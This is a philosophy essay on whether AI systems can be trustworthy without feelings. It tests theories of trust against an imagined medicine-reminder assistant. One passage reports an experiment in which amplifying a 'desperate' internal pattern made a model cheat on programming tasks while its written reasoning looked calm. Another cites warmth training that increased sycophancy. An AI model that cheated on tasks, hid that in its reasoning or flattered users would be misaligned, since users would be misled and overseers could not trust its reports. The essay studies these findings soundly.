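# Can a machine be trustworthy if it feels nothing? Trust, sincerity and reliability

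## Trust, reliance and three meanings of "feeling trustworthy"

Trust is an attitude that people take towards those they depend on and hope to find trustworthy. It lets them leave a child with a sitter or act on a doctor's advice without checking up on them, but it also exposes them to loss if the other person fails them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophical work on the subject takes trust between people as its model, and people have feelings and intentions. Conversational AI systems fit that model badly because they give advice and express sympathy, yet nobody has established that they feel anything. Whether such a system could still be trustworthy depends on which parts of trust require an inner state in the trusted party and which require only the right conduct.

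For example, an elderly man lives alone and has several medicines to take each day. An assistant on his kitchen table, a speaker with a small screen, runs on a language model (a program that produces text). At eight every morning it reminds him, in a warm voice, to take his tablets. One day he realises at lunchtime that he missed the morning dose. He asks the assistant what to do, and it tells him.

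Devices close to this one are already on sale. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head. Fortune (2026) reported that it can start a conversation when its user enters the room and remind them to take their medication. According to Oitzman and Demaitre (2026), its maker has built several large language models into it. *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, from the American seniors' organisation AARP, profiles a user in Maryland who has ten medicines to remember and keeps an ElliQ beside her favourite chair. The imagined assistant goes further by also advising on missed doses.

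### Reliance, and what trust adds to it

According to the account the philosopher Richard Holton gave in 1994, to rely on something is to plan on its happening. A person can do this while doubting that it will happen, and the event need not involve another person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of relying on the weather not to turn suddenly cold and on a chair not to collapse. The elderly man relies on his assistant in this sense from the day he stops marking his tablets on the calendar.

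Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus a further factor. They disagree about what the factor is, but many detect it with a test that goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Disappointment is the fitting response when mere reliance fails, but when trust fails, the trustor (the party who trusts) has grounds to feel betrayed, or at least let down. A friend who repeats a secret betrays the person who shared it. A broken alarm clock may make its owner late for work, and the owner may have a complaint against the manufacturer, but the clock has not betrayed anyone.

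Baier's own example shows that we can rely on people, as we do on objects, without trusting them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, since they were only counting on his routine. Reliance can also outlast trust. Baier pointed out that after a poisoning, customers may keep buying from the same shop because they expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but rely on those shoppers' fear of the guards.

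Alberto Giubilini, writing on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, discussed Holton's example of a rock climber who can grasp either a rope or a companion's hand. Even if both are equally likely to hold, the climber has reason to feel let down if the companion makes no effort to pull, but not if the rope snaps. Giubilini held that tools, like the rope, can be more or less reliable, but that the word "trustworthy" does not apply to them. In a 1996 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia, Karen Jones also held that people can only rely on machinery and reserved trust for agents, but she allowed that an agent might be artificial. On her view, whether the medicine assistant can be trusted or only relied on depends on whether it is an agent with something like a will, and the fact that it is a machine does not settle this.

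The betrayal test has weaknesses. It concerns whether betrayal would be a fitting response, so if the man felt betrayed after bad advice, that would not by itself prove that the assistant had betrayed him. Zac Cogley complained that philosophers had used feelings of betrayal as their standard test while hardly examining betrayal itself. Parents may also hand the car keys to a teenager they half expect to misuse them, hoping to encourage responsibility. If the teenager does misuse them, disappointment seems more fitting than betrayal, yet many philosophers count this as trust. Kelsall went further and denied that trust is a form of reliance at all. On this account, it is enough to believe that the other person would keep a commitment if one relied on them. This last dispute matters little for the medicine assistant, because the man relies on it every morning.

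### Trusting someone to do something

People seldom trust one another with everything. Trust usually involves a trustor, a trustee and a task, which the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote as "A trusts B to do X". Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which draws attention to what the trustor could lose. A minority of philosophers think that a simpler relation, "A trusts B", is more basic; Paul Faulkner gave the example of an infant who trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. For the assistant, however, the three-part form is the useful one, because we can't clearly answer whether it is trustworthy until we specify the task.

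The man's two uses of the assistant show why. A reminder at eight o'clock is a fixed act at a fixed time, which a kitchen timer could provide. Advice about a missed dose requires judgement, because it depends on which medicine he missed, how late it is and what else he takes. Baier thought trust typically leaves room for judgement, with the trustor letting the trustee decide, within limits, how best to look after the thing in question. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if the intention was kind. Baier's 1991 lectures, *Trust*, illustrate the opposite failing with a man who gives his bank a standing order to send the same flowers every birthday. Someone might say they can trust him to remember the date, but only ironically. The morning reminder is much like the standing order. The advice about the missed dose is closer to what people ordinarily entrust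 to one another, and an assistant that has never missed a reminder may still be poor at giving it.

Trust in a person to do a particular thing also involves vulnerability, competence and willingness. The man is vulnerable because wrong advice could make him ill. If his daughter rang a pharmacist to check every answer, he would be much safer, but with enough checking he would no longer be trusting the assistant. Competence means having the knowledge and skill that the task needs. It applies to a machine fairly easily, since the advice about the dose is either sound or not. Willingness is harder to apply. A pharmacist who knows the right answer may be too busy or indifferent to give it, and a patient who trusts the pharmacist counts on that not happening. It is unclear what in the assistant would correspond to willingness, or whether it would have to include caring about the man.

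Trust is something the trustor has, and trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so either can exist without the other. The man may trust the assistant completely while it gives him bad advice about his tablets, and a customer may disbelieve excellent advice because the pharmacist is brusque. People usually decide whether to trust based on perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy someone or something seems, and here it misleads both the man and the customer. Reliability, by contrast, is the probability that something does what its task requires under stated conditions, and even an alarm clock can be very reliable.

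### Three things that "feeling trustworthy" can mean

Someone who says a machine "feels trustworthy" may mean that it has the kind of feelings that make people trustworthy, that something inside it plays the same role as those feelings, or that it seems trustworthy to its user.

A felt state is a conscious experience, such as caring about someone or feeling guilt. The man's daughter has one when she lies awake wondering whether he took his evening tablets. In her 1991 lectures, Baier treated such states as part of trustworthiness. She said a trustworthy person feels some concern for those who trust them, and that this concern shows most when things go wrong, though she added that people can fake it.

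A functional state is an internal state that one identifies by its effects on behaviour, whether or not anyone feels anything. One might arise in the assistant when the man describes a dangerous mix of tablets, and cause it to ask further questions, decline to guess and tell him to ring his doctor. Researchers have found states that at least resemble this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports patterns of activity inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". In one test, a user told the model they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards life-threatening amounts, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, before the model began its reply. When the researchers artificially strengthened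 or weakened such patterns in other tests, the model's behaviour changed. They stressed that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

Researchers disagree about how closely these patterns function like emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argued that Claude's patterns influence its output without reorganising its processing in this way. They do not consider conscious feeling necessary for emotion, so their objection does not depend on whether Claude has it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues separately that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, such as the user or a character in a story. The "afraid" pattern in the Tylenol test might therefore represent the situation as frightening for the user without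 the assistant being in a state of alarm.

An impression of trustworthiness exists in the user's mind. The assistant creates one with its warm voice, its patience, its use of the man's first name and a sympathetic phrase before the advice. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. A model can be warm by this definition without having any intent.

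Felt state, functional state and impression can vary independently. An exhausted carer may love the old man but speak to him curtly and forget his tablets. The feeling is there, but it lacks its usual effect on behaviour and the carer doesn't make a good impression. A talking clock with a kindly recorded voice makes a good impression without having either the feeling or the functional state. An internal state can also affect behaviour without any outward sign of that state. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a "desperate" pattern in Claude, the model cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

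The felt state and the functional state are the hardest pair to separate. Some philosophers of mind hold that a state with all the functions of care would be care, feeling included. Even if they are right, the states researchers have so far found in language models have only some of those functions, so finding one does not settle whether the model feels anything.

### How a language model comes to sound kind

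The assistant's manner of speaking comes from its training. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. Predicting well requires a grasp of how different people write and what they are likely to say, so the model learns to continue a text in the voice of many characters, including kind ones. Developers then train it further to play one character, the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe this later training as refining a character that the model could already simulate.

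Much of the refining relies on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the basic method. Developers collect people's judgements about which of several answers is better and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new answers by how much people are predicted to like them. They then adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Lambert illustrates the effect of style with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and recommends rest. Both give much the same practical advice, but if the people who judge the answers prefer the warmer one, the model will learn to write that way.

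Kind words alone do not show kindness. The assistant tells the old man that missing a dose must have been worrying because people write such sentences to one another and because similar sentences scored well in training. This fully explains the sentence whether or not the assistant is concerned about him, so he cannot tell from the sentence whether it is.

Users can also adjust the tone after training, as in ChatGPT, where they can turn warmth up or down. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains the higher setting as an instruction to "Sound more sincere and kind", with the system's capabilities unchanged. Retraining a model for warmth, however, may make it less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer, their error rate on a set of medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points.

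## What each theory of trust requires of the one trusted

The elderly man's pharmacist and his assistant may give him the same advice about a missed tablet. If only the pharmacist is trustworthy, something other than the advice must make the difference. Philosophers have proposed, among other things, her motives, her response to a patient's dependence on her, and the duties of her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main theories by how much the trustee's motive matters. On risk-assessment theories, any motive will do if it is likely to last. On motives-based theories, the trustee must act from a particular kind of motive. A further group of theories starts from what the trustor may rightly expect and leaves the motive largely open. Competence matters on nearly all of these theories, so we can assume that the assistant's advice on missed doses is usually sound. The theories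 differ over what else trustworthiness requires.

### Good odds and self-interest

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the least demanding definition in 1988. He defined trusting someone as assigning a particular probability to their doing something that affects our plans, before we can monitor whether they do it. Someone is trustworthy if they are likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, for us to consider cooperating with them.

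How reliable the assistant must be depends on the stakes. Suppose good advice would benefit the man by G and bad advice would harm him by L. Following advice that is right with probability p does more good than harm on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p exceeds L/(G + L). If the harm would be nine times the benefit, p must exceed 0.9, and if ninety-nine times, 0.99. So the man could reasonably follow the assistant's advice about a late vitamin pill and reject its advice about a blood thinner.

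On this definition it does not matter why the trustee acts. Karen Jones attacked it for that reason in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an early version of a paper she published in 2012. A person likely to act out of fear, habit or vanity would count as trustworthy, as would one likely to act out of goodwill. Trustworthy people in this sense need share only the likelihood that they will act, so calling them trustworthy cannot explain why they act, and there can be no general way to encourage trustworthiness. Defenders of the definition can answer that a trustor deciding whether to cooperate needs only a prediction. Jones conceded part of this, since she thought that Gambetta's notion of trust, unlike his notion of trustworthiness, could explain some things. But the definition gives no way to tell trust from reliance, so it cannot explain why a broken promise hurts in a way that a broken clock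 does not.

In Russell Hardin's encapsulated-interest theory, a trustworthy person wants to keep a relationship going and so has a selfish reason to look after the interests the other party is counting on them to protect. For example, a plumber mends a boiler properly because he wants the customer's business next year.

The encyclopedia tests the theory with an employer who treats the women on his staff well because he wants them to stay so that he can daydream about having sex with them. This motive leads him to serve most of their interests, so he is trustworthy by Hardin's definition. The women don't know his reason, and would be unlikely to agree if they did. Hardin could reply that trust covers only certain matters. If the women count on him for fair pay and decent treatment, he provides both, and his daydreams fall outside what they trusted him with. This reply works only if they are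 not also counting on him to see them as colleagues, and most employees probably do count on that.

Jones found a second problem in Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, and both profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money he has borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Hardin can accept this outcome because Trifonov's interest ended with the relationship. For Jones, it shows that Trifonov was never responding to the officer's dependence on him. He had met the officer's expectations because doing so happened to be profitable.

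The medicine assistant has no obvious stake in keeping the man as a user. If he pays a subscription, the company that makes the assistant does have one, which gives it a reason to protect those of his interests that keep him paying. On Hardin's theory, the company might then be trustworthy, with the device as its instrument. But the company also has a reason to please him so that he renews, and this may conflict with telling him that he has mixed up his tablets.

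### Goodwill and character

Baier thought that when we trust someone, we depend on their goodwill, a favourable concern for us or for what we care about. People who count on Kant's habits, or on other shoppers' fear of the guards, are not depending on goodwill. But trust and mere reliance often occur together. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep dangerous food off the shelves, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. Goodwill explains the difference between betrayal and disappointment, because feeling betrayed is appropriate when we relied on someone's goodwill and they acted from selfishness, ill will or indifference.

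Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Andrew Kirton's *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* gives a domestic example. To get her flatmate Izzy to buy her dinner, Maria lies that she has a deadline and cannot pay her back for now. Maria depends on Izzy's kindness, but she is using Izzy rather than trusting her. Zac Cogley responded by adding that a trustor believes the trustee owes them goodwill, which Maria does not believe. The trickster is therefore a much bigger problem for Baier's account of trust than for what she required of the trustee, since Izzy's goodwill was never in doubt.

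Trust in strangers challenges the goodwill requirement more directly. We ask strangers for directions in foreign cities and fall asleep beside them on trains. Soldiers who raise a white flag trust their enemies not to fire. Onora O'Neill and, in later work, Jones argued that we can trust people in such cases without supposing that they have goodwill towards us. Baier had used these examples herself, and allowed that the goodwill might be minimal. Another reply, which the encyclopedia associates with Carolyn McLeod, is that we trust strangers to stand by their moral values. On this view, the person in the next seat on the train needs only ordinary decency, not concern for the sleeper in particular.

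Both replies broaden the goodwill requirement, and it is unclear how far it can be broadened. In 1996 Jones defended a broad version in which goodwill could come from friendly feeling, but also from benevolence, honesty or conscientiousness. She added that the trustor expects the trustee to be favourably moved by the thought that the trustor is counting on them. This addition accounts for unwelcome trust, since someone who resents an acquaintance's constant requests for help objects to being counted on, not to being thought kind.

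Jones later gave up the theory. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the theory excludes too many trustworthy people. She described snarling at the world on a bad morning and still coming through for some of the people counting on her. *Demoralising Trust* gives the opposite case of a doctor so concerned with kindness that she hesitates to give bad news, although her patients trust her to be frank. If goodwill also includes honesty and conscientiousness, Jones concluded, it means little more than some positive motive, which may not even be directed at the trustor.

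If goodwill is friendly feeling, the medicine assistant needs a feeling that nobody has shown it to have. On the broad version of goodwill, a stable tendency to protect the man's health might be enough, provided it works as a motive and does not just look like one from outside.

Nancy Nyquist Potter looked beyond single motives to character. She distinguished specific trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from full trustworthiness, which is a virtue on Aristotle's model. A fully trustworthy person's character leads them to look after what others entrust to them, without doing too little or, like Baier's purple-painting babysitter, too much.

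Jones argued that trustworthiness cannot be a virtue because it can conflict with itself. For example, a genocidal army may count on a spy in its ranks to help its campaign, while the liberation forces count on the same spy to stop it. Being trustworthy to the liberators requires being untrustworthy to the army. Honesty does not conflict with itself in this way, because it can never require a lie, though justice may. The encyclopedia describes two replies Potter could make. She could hold that the spy disappoints the army's trust without being untrustworthy, or that the spy is untrustworthy only in the specific sense.

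This theory requires feeling because it treats full trustworthiness as a virtue, which Jones describes as a stable set of dispositions to act, feel, perceive and recognise certain reasons. If the assistant feels nothing, it lacks one part of full trustworthiness, however well it looks after the man's tablets.

### What the trustor may expect

Holton's own theory, from 1994, concerns the trustor's attitude. Following P. F. Strawson, he distinguished treating someone as a person responsible for their actions, which he called the participant stance, from treating them as an object to use or work around. To trust someone is to rely on them while taking the participant stance and being ready to feel betrayed. The theory easily explains why the confidence trickster doesn't trust the victim he relies on. He treats the victim as an instrument, and if the trick fails, he is frustrated but not betrayed.

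Katherine Hawley answered with an example in which one partner cooks dinner every night and the other comes to rely on it. His gratitude shows that he takes the participant stance, treating the cook as a person rather than an appliance. But he also knows that the cook does not want dinner to become a matter of trust between them. If there is no dinner one evening, he has no reason to feel betrayed, even though he relied on the cook and took the participant stance. Jones raised a different problem, that feeling betrayed would also be the wrong response when a trustee fails by accident.

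Margaret Urban Walker's theory offers a way to explain the dinner example, in which the partner predicts that the cook will make dinner but does not think the cook owes it to him. In her view, holding people responsible means having normative expectations of them, which are expectations about what they ought to do as well as predictions of what they will do. A trustworthy person does what they should, whether from goodwill, pride in the job, an impersonal sense of obligation or even fear of penalties. Walker differs sharply from Baier in allowing fear as a motive.

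Hawley thought that this failed to explain the most important thing: what makes a normative expectation appropriate. People can have quite unreasonable ones. A lonely customer may think that the pharmacist ought to telephone every evening, but the pharmacist is not untrustworthy for failing to call.

Neither Holton nor Walker requires the trustee to have any particular feeling. Their theories instead raise a problem about the assistant's responsibility. The man can take the participant stance towards it and scold it for a missed reminder, but the scolding is fitting only if the assistant can answer for what it does. If it cannot, his normative expectations belong with the company that made it.

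### Treating someone's reliance as a reason

Jones gave up the idea that trustworthy agents share goodwill and proposed instead that they share a way of reasoning. Under her 2012 definition, B is trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason need not outweigh every other reason, so a pharmacist who leaves one customer waiting because another has collapsed is still trustworthy.

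People can reason this way from various motives. A friend may respond out of affection and a doctor out of conscientiousness, and both give weight to the thought "he's counting on me." Jones argued that fear cannot be such a motive. A frightened employee keeps careful track of what the boss expects, but only to avoid punishment. If the employee knows that nobody will punish a failure this time, the boss's dependence no longer has any influence. Trifonov fails the same test, because the officer's reliance mattered to him only while there was money in it. Jones could also explain why goodwill had looked essential, since responding to someone's dependence already shows them a little goodwill, even if nothing further lies behind it.

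In Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit's version, the trustor makes the reliance plain and expects the trustee to give it weight. This excludes trust that the trustee doesn't know about, which Baier believed is common. The man may trust the technician who packs his tablets, though she has never heard of him. Jones's definition is somewhat more accommodating because it concerns what the trustee would do. A technician who would respond if she realised that he was counting on her can be trustworthy before she realises it. But if she packs the tablets correctly without ever recognising that anyone depends on them, under Jones's theory she is not exercising trustworthiness. Anyone who shares Baier's view will find that too strict.

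Jones's definition does not require B to feel anything, but it does require B to recognise that A is counting on them and, roughly, what for. People often express their reliance vaguely, so this can take social skill as well as reasoning. Jones also described a more demanding ideal, "rich trustworthiness", which also requires knowing the limits of one's competence and signalling to others what one can be counted on for. A pharmacist who makes it clear that she is unsure about a rare drug meets this standard better than one who guesses correctly.

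A talking clock clearly fails Jones's definition, because nothing in it registers that anyone depends on it. The medicine assistant is a harder case. Suppose the man mentions that he lives alone and will do whatever it recommends. If the assistant then takes more care than it would with a student asking the same question for an essay, his reliance has made a difference. Jones's test for fear suggests also checking whether it still takes that care when it has no prospect of reward or correction. A functional state might produce this pattern whether or not the assistant felt anything, but the evidence described earlier does not establish such a state. The "afraid" pattern that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude followed the danger of the dose, and a system can represent danger without giving weight to the user's reliance on its answer. Even if a system passed both checks, people could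 still dispute whether it was deliberating with reasons, as Jones's definition requires, or only behaving as if it were.

### Commitment without motive

Hawley's 2014 theory defines trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Someone is trustworthy in some respect if they act in line with their commitments, whatever their reasons. Commitments can come with a role or build up through mutual expectations, without a spoken promise, and they can be trivial or unwanted.

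This explains the dinner example, because the cook never committed to providing the dinner. It also means that a trustee can be trustworthy to someone they are not thinking about. If a friend promises someone's daughter a lift home from a party, the girl's parent can trust the friend to keep that promise even though it was made to the daughter.

A theory of trust can ignore motives and still distinguish trustworthiness from reliability, as an example of Hawley's, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows. A colleague who is a bad judge of quantities always brings too much lunch to work, and someone else eats the leftovers. The colleague is a reliable source of lunch but is not trustworthy in providing it, because they never undertook to do so. Now suppose the two enjoy eating together, the colleague describes tomorrow's menu, and the other person says they are looking forward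 to it. The colleague may bring food as often as before, and for the same reasons, but if one day there is none, it now seems reasonable for the other person to feel betrayed and expect an apology.

So the colleague can go from being merely reliable to being trustworthy while the probability that lunch arrives stays the same. The colleague's commitments change, which requires no new feeling or motive. On Gambetta's definition, the two situations would be equivalent as long as the odds were equal. On Hawley's view, we distrust a careless colleague because we think they have a commitment but do not rely on them to meet it, and we need not suspect them of ill will.

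Kirton argued that people can trust others to do something those others have not committed to do, using the case of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. A destroyer reached the survivors after about twelve hours. Its crew first rescued the officers, who were fairly safe in lifeboats. The veteran and seven or eight other enlisted men were clinging to a raft and had to wait another six or seven hours, during which some of them drowned. The rescuers were following a known naval procedure, but the veteran felt betrayed. He had trusted his own side to save him, even though its commitment was to save the officers first.

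Kirton considered three replies on Hawley's behalf. The first is that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to the men on the raft. Kirton thought this was ad hoc, since the rescuers' explicit procedure ruled it out. The second is that the veteran wrongly believed they had such a commitment, which Kirton thought misdescribes someone who understood the procedure. The third is that the rescuers did not betray the veteran, although he felt betrayed. Kirton accepted this distinction but thought that a theory of trust has to explain the feeling. His own explanation is that people need secure attachments, and that in matters of trust they care whether they matter to the other person or group for their own sake.

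The case weakens Hawley's account of trust more than her account of trustworthiness. It shows that people can feel betrayed by someone who has kept every commitment, but not that keeping commitments requires an inner state. Kirton's explanation does suggest, however, that the man might feel let down by an assistant that kept every commitment and gave excellent advice, if he discovered that he did not matter to it at all.

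*Demoralising Trust* also bases trust on commitments but restores the role of motive. The trustor expects the trustee to act because a commitment moves them to, and that commitment may be to a person, a project or a value, and need not be moral. This suits close relationships, in which people often hope for more than morality demands and can be badly hurt when nobody has done anything wrong. It also requires more of the assistant, which would need a commitment that actually drove its behaviour.

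Hawley's original view requires less. The assistant would be trustworthy about the morning reminder if it had a commitment to give one and gave it. The company can clearly take on such a commitment by selling the device as a medication aid. It is less clear whether the assistant can have a commitment of its own, which depends partly on whether a machine can make a promise.

### Trust in things that are not agents

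All the theories so far treat the trustee as an agent of some kind. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that does not require an agent, in which a person stops questioning whether something will perform its function. A climber who trusts a rope puts worries about it out of mind, and someone who trusts an online calendar follows it without checking. Neither the rope nor the calendar needs goodwill or responsiveness to its users to be trusted in this way.

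An essay in the New Statesman (2021) uses the same idea of unquestioning trust to answer the objection that objects can disappoint but not betray. People who trust an outside system in this way make it part of how they think and act, much like their own memory. People feel betrayed by parts of themselves, for instance when they lose control of their hands or their memory suddenly fails, and a device they have built into their lives can produce the same feeling when it breaks. The essay warns that these unguarded connections are dangerous as well as efficient.

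Nguyen presented the unquestioning attitude as one distinctive form of trust alongside others. It therefore does not have to cover the parents who lend their teenager the car, even though they seem to trust while still having questions.

Other philosophers have argued that trust extends to objects. Jonathan Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, held that people trust ladders to bear their weight, against the usual view that they only rely on them. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, held that trust at its most basic is a stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs, and that people take it towards their senses and surroundings as well as towards one another. She set aside what makes anyone trustworthy. These theories readily explain how the elderly man could trust his assistant, but they give much less guidance on whether he should, because he can stop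 questioning a bad device as completely as a good one. If Nguyen's kind of trust has a matching form of trustworthiness, it is presumably performing the function well enough that not questioning it is safe.

### The medicine assistant under each theory

These theories give feeling a larger role in the person who trusts than in the one trusted. In her 1991 lectures, Baier described trust as having a special "feel", which people notice most when they lose it, as when they walk from a friendly neighbourhood into a tense one. Jones's 1996 theory made trust partly an emotional attitude of optimism, and Holton's includes a readiness to feel betrayed. Paul Faulkner used "affective trust" to mean relying on someone in the expectation that they ought to prove dependable and will do so for that reason. In each theory, the elderly man has the attitude, and he can have it whether or not the assistant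 feels anything.

The table shows what each theory requires of the trustee beyond competence. Requiring a motive means requiring a feeling only if the theory makes feeling part of the motive.

| Theory | What the trustee must have | Inner state required | Result for the medicine assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Gambetta) | A high enough chance of acting helpfully | No particular inner state | Trustworthy where its advice is right often enough for the stakes |
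| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | A selfish reason to serve the trustor's interests | Motive | Probably not; its maker may qualify |
| Goodwill (Baier) | Concern for the trustor or for what they care about | Motive; a felt state if goodwill means friendly feeling | Not established if feeling is necessary; otherwise open |
| Goodwill (Jones, 1996) | Goodwill in a broad sense, and being moved by the trustor's reliance | Motive and responsiveness | Open |
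| Virtue (Potter) | A trustworthy character | Felt state, as one part of the virtue | Not if it feels nothing |
| Participant stance (Holton) | Fitness to be held responsible | No particular inner state | Depends on whether it can answer for its actions |
| Normative expectation (Walker) | Conduct that meets legitimate expectations | No particular inner state | Depends on whether obligations can apply to it |
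| Trust-responsiveness (Jones, 2012; McGeer and Pettit) | A disposition to treat the trustor's reliance as a reason | Responsiveness | Open; a functional state might be enough |
| Commitment (Hawley) | A commitment, and conduct that meets it | No inner state | Trustworthy if it can have commitments and keeps them |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | A function to perform | No inner state | He can trust it; whether he should depends on how well it works |

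Only Potter's virtue and the narrow reading of Baier's goodwill require feeling. For most of the other theories, the difficulty is whether a machine has the right kind of agency. An assistant could give perfect advice and still fall outside Walker's theory if it has no obligations, or outside Hawley's if only its maker can make commitments. Mark Ryan's case against trustworthy AI draws on both feeling and agency, while function-based accounts try to avoid both difficulties by starting from what a machine is for.

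## The argument that programs only act as though they are trustworthy

Someone who tells the elderly man that he can't trust his medicine assistant might mean that it makes too many mistakes, a problem that greater accuracy would resolve. Or they might mean that it is the wrong kind of thing to trust or distrust, however good its advice. Giubilini drew this distinction in discussing ChatGPT. Critics who raise the second objection think the assistant can only act as though it were trustworthy, because nothing in it cares about the man or can answer for what happens to him.

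Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) gives a detailed version of this argument. Ryan criticises the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had asked for ethical guidelines. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) call for trust in the technology as well as in the people and organisations behind it. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology.

### Ryan's argument

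Ryan sorted theories of trust into three accounts. On the rational account, the trustor predicts what the trustee will do, and the trustee's motive doesn't matter. The trustee acts out of goodwill on the affective account and out of a commitment to the trustor on the normative account. Ryan then listed five characteristics of trust: confidence, competence, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and the right kind of motive.

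1. If A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B fails.
2. A may also feel betrayed if B fails, and A expects B to act from goodwill or from a normative commitment.
3. The rational account leaves out betrayal and motive. It therefore describes reliance, not trust.
4. To act from goodwill, B must be moved by A's trust, which requires conscious feeling. AI has no conscious feelings.
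5. To have a normative commitment, B must be morally responsible for what it does. AI is not.
6. AI therefore meets only the conditions of the rational account, so people can rely on it but cannot trust it.
7. Something can be trustworthy only if it is a possible object of trust. AI therefore cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan readily granted that AI can have the three characteristics in the first premise. People already put themselves at risk from self-driving cars and from software that approves loans. Many lack confidence in AI, but people once lacked it in trains and telephones too. He treated competence mainly as an engineering problem, since chess programs were weak in the early 1990s and now beat everyone. He made an exception for moral competence, which he illustrated with a friend who promises to climb Everest with him. The friend may be capable of keeping promises but too unfit to reach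 the summit.

Betrayal is where he thought AI fails. He grouped it with computers, lifts and dogs, which can disappoint their owners but not betray them.

To show that the rational account describes only reliance, Ryan drew on two observations by Onora O'Neill. People sometimes trust those with poor records, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. And competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but they may reasonably differ over whether to trust that person. Both observations show that trust can go beyond the evidence, but not that *trustworthiness* is more than reliability, because a former enemy might deserve trust simply by being likely to keep the peace. Hawley's example of the colleague with the surplus lunches supports Ryan better, since the colleague's trustworthiness changes while their reliability stays the same.

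Ryan based the premise about feeling on Jones's 1996 theory, in which the trustee is "moved" by being counted on. He took "moved" to mean an emotional response. He accepted that developers might program AI to have "motivational states", but thought that nothing could matter to a system without feelings. A defender of AI could reply that Jones later abandoned this theory for one that does not require feeling, so Ryan's premise would need a new argument.

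Ryan's case against holding machines morally responsible is partly a warning that companies could shift blame onto them. Andreas Matthias had argued that it is unfair to blame designers for what learning machines do, because the designers no longer control them. Ryan answered that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disown a crash because the car had made its own decision. He was right that makers should remain answerable, but this doesn't settle whether the machine is answerable too, since a hospital can be liable for a nurse's negligence while the nurse is also to blame.

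Ryan added a condition that concerns the machine itself. A responsible trustee must understand the relationship and be free to break trust for a good moral reason. In his example, a friend asks him to keep a secret, and the secret is that the friend has a kidnapped politician in the basement. A language model can say that one should call the police, but critics and defenders of AI would disagree about whether this shows the understanding Ryan had in mind.

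He also limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems designed for specific tasks. He set aside general AI, which could solve unfamiliar problems without human help, because in 2020 it was speculative and the expert group had not been writing about it. The model inside the medicine assistant does not fit his definition of narrow AI well, because the same model could explain a prescription, write to the council about a broken street lamp and debug a program. A model could do all of this without feeling anything or being responsible, so Ryan's conclusion might still hold for it, but his paper does not establish that. Nobody wrote the assistant's sympathetic replies in advance, so his description of artificial emotion as a "pre-defined and programmed response" no longer fits.

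### A chauffeur that would not run a red light

One of Ryan's examples of misplaced trust comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagined owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to reach hospital urgently, so he tells Johnny-Bot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani said he would feel let down, but he thought it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its software prevented it from doing anything else.

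Ryan concluded that only full moral agents can betray us. Yet Tavani (2015), in *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics*, argued that people and artificial agents can have relationships of trust, at levels that depend on how autonomous the machine is, how much the person has at stake and whether the two deal with each other directly. So the same story can support limited trust or none, depending on whether trust requires the possibility of full betrayal.

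The story is also an odd test of betrayal, because Johnny-Bot did its job. A human chauffeur who refused to run the light might misjudge the risk and infuriate the passenger, but few people would call the refusal a betrayal. A clearer test would be a robot that promised to drive to the hospital and then drove somewhere else.

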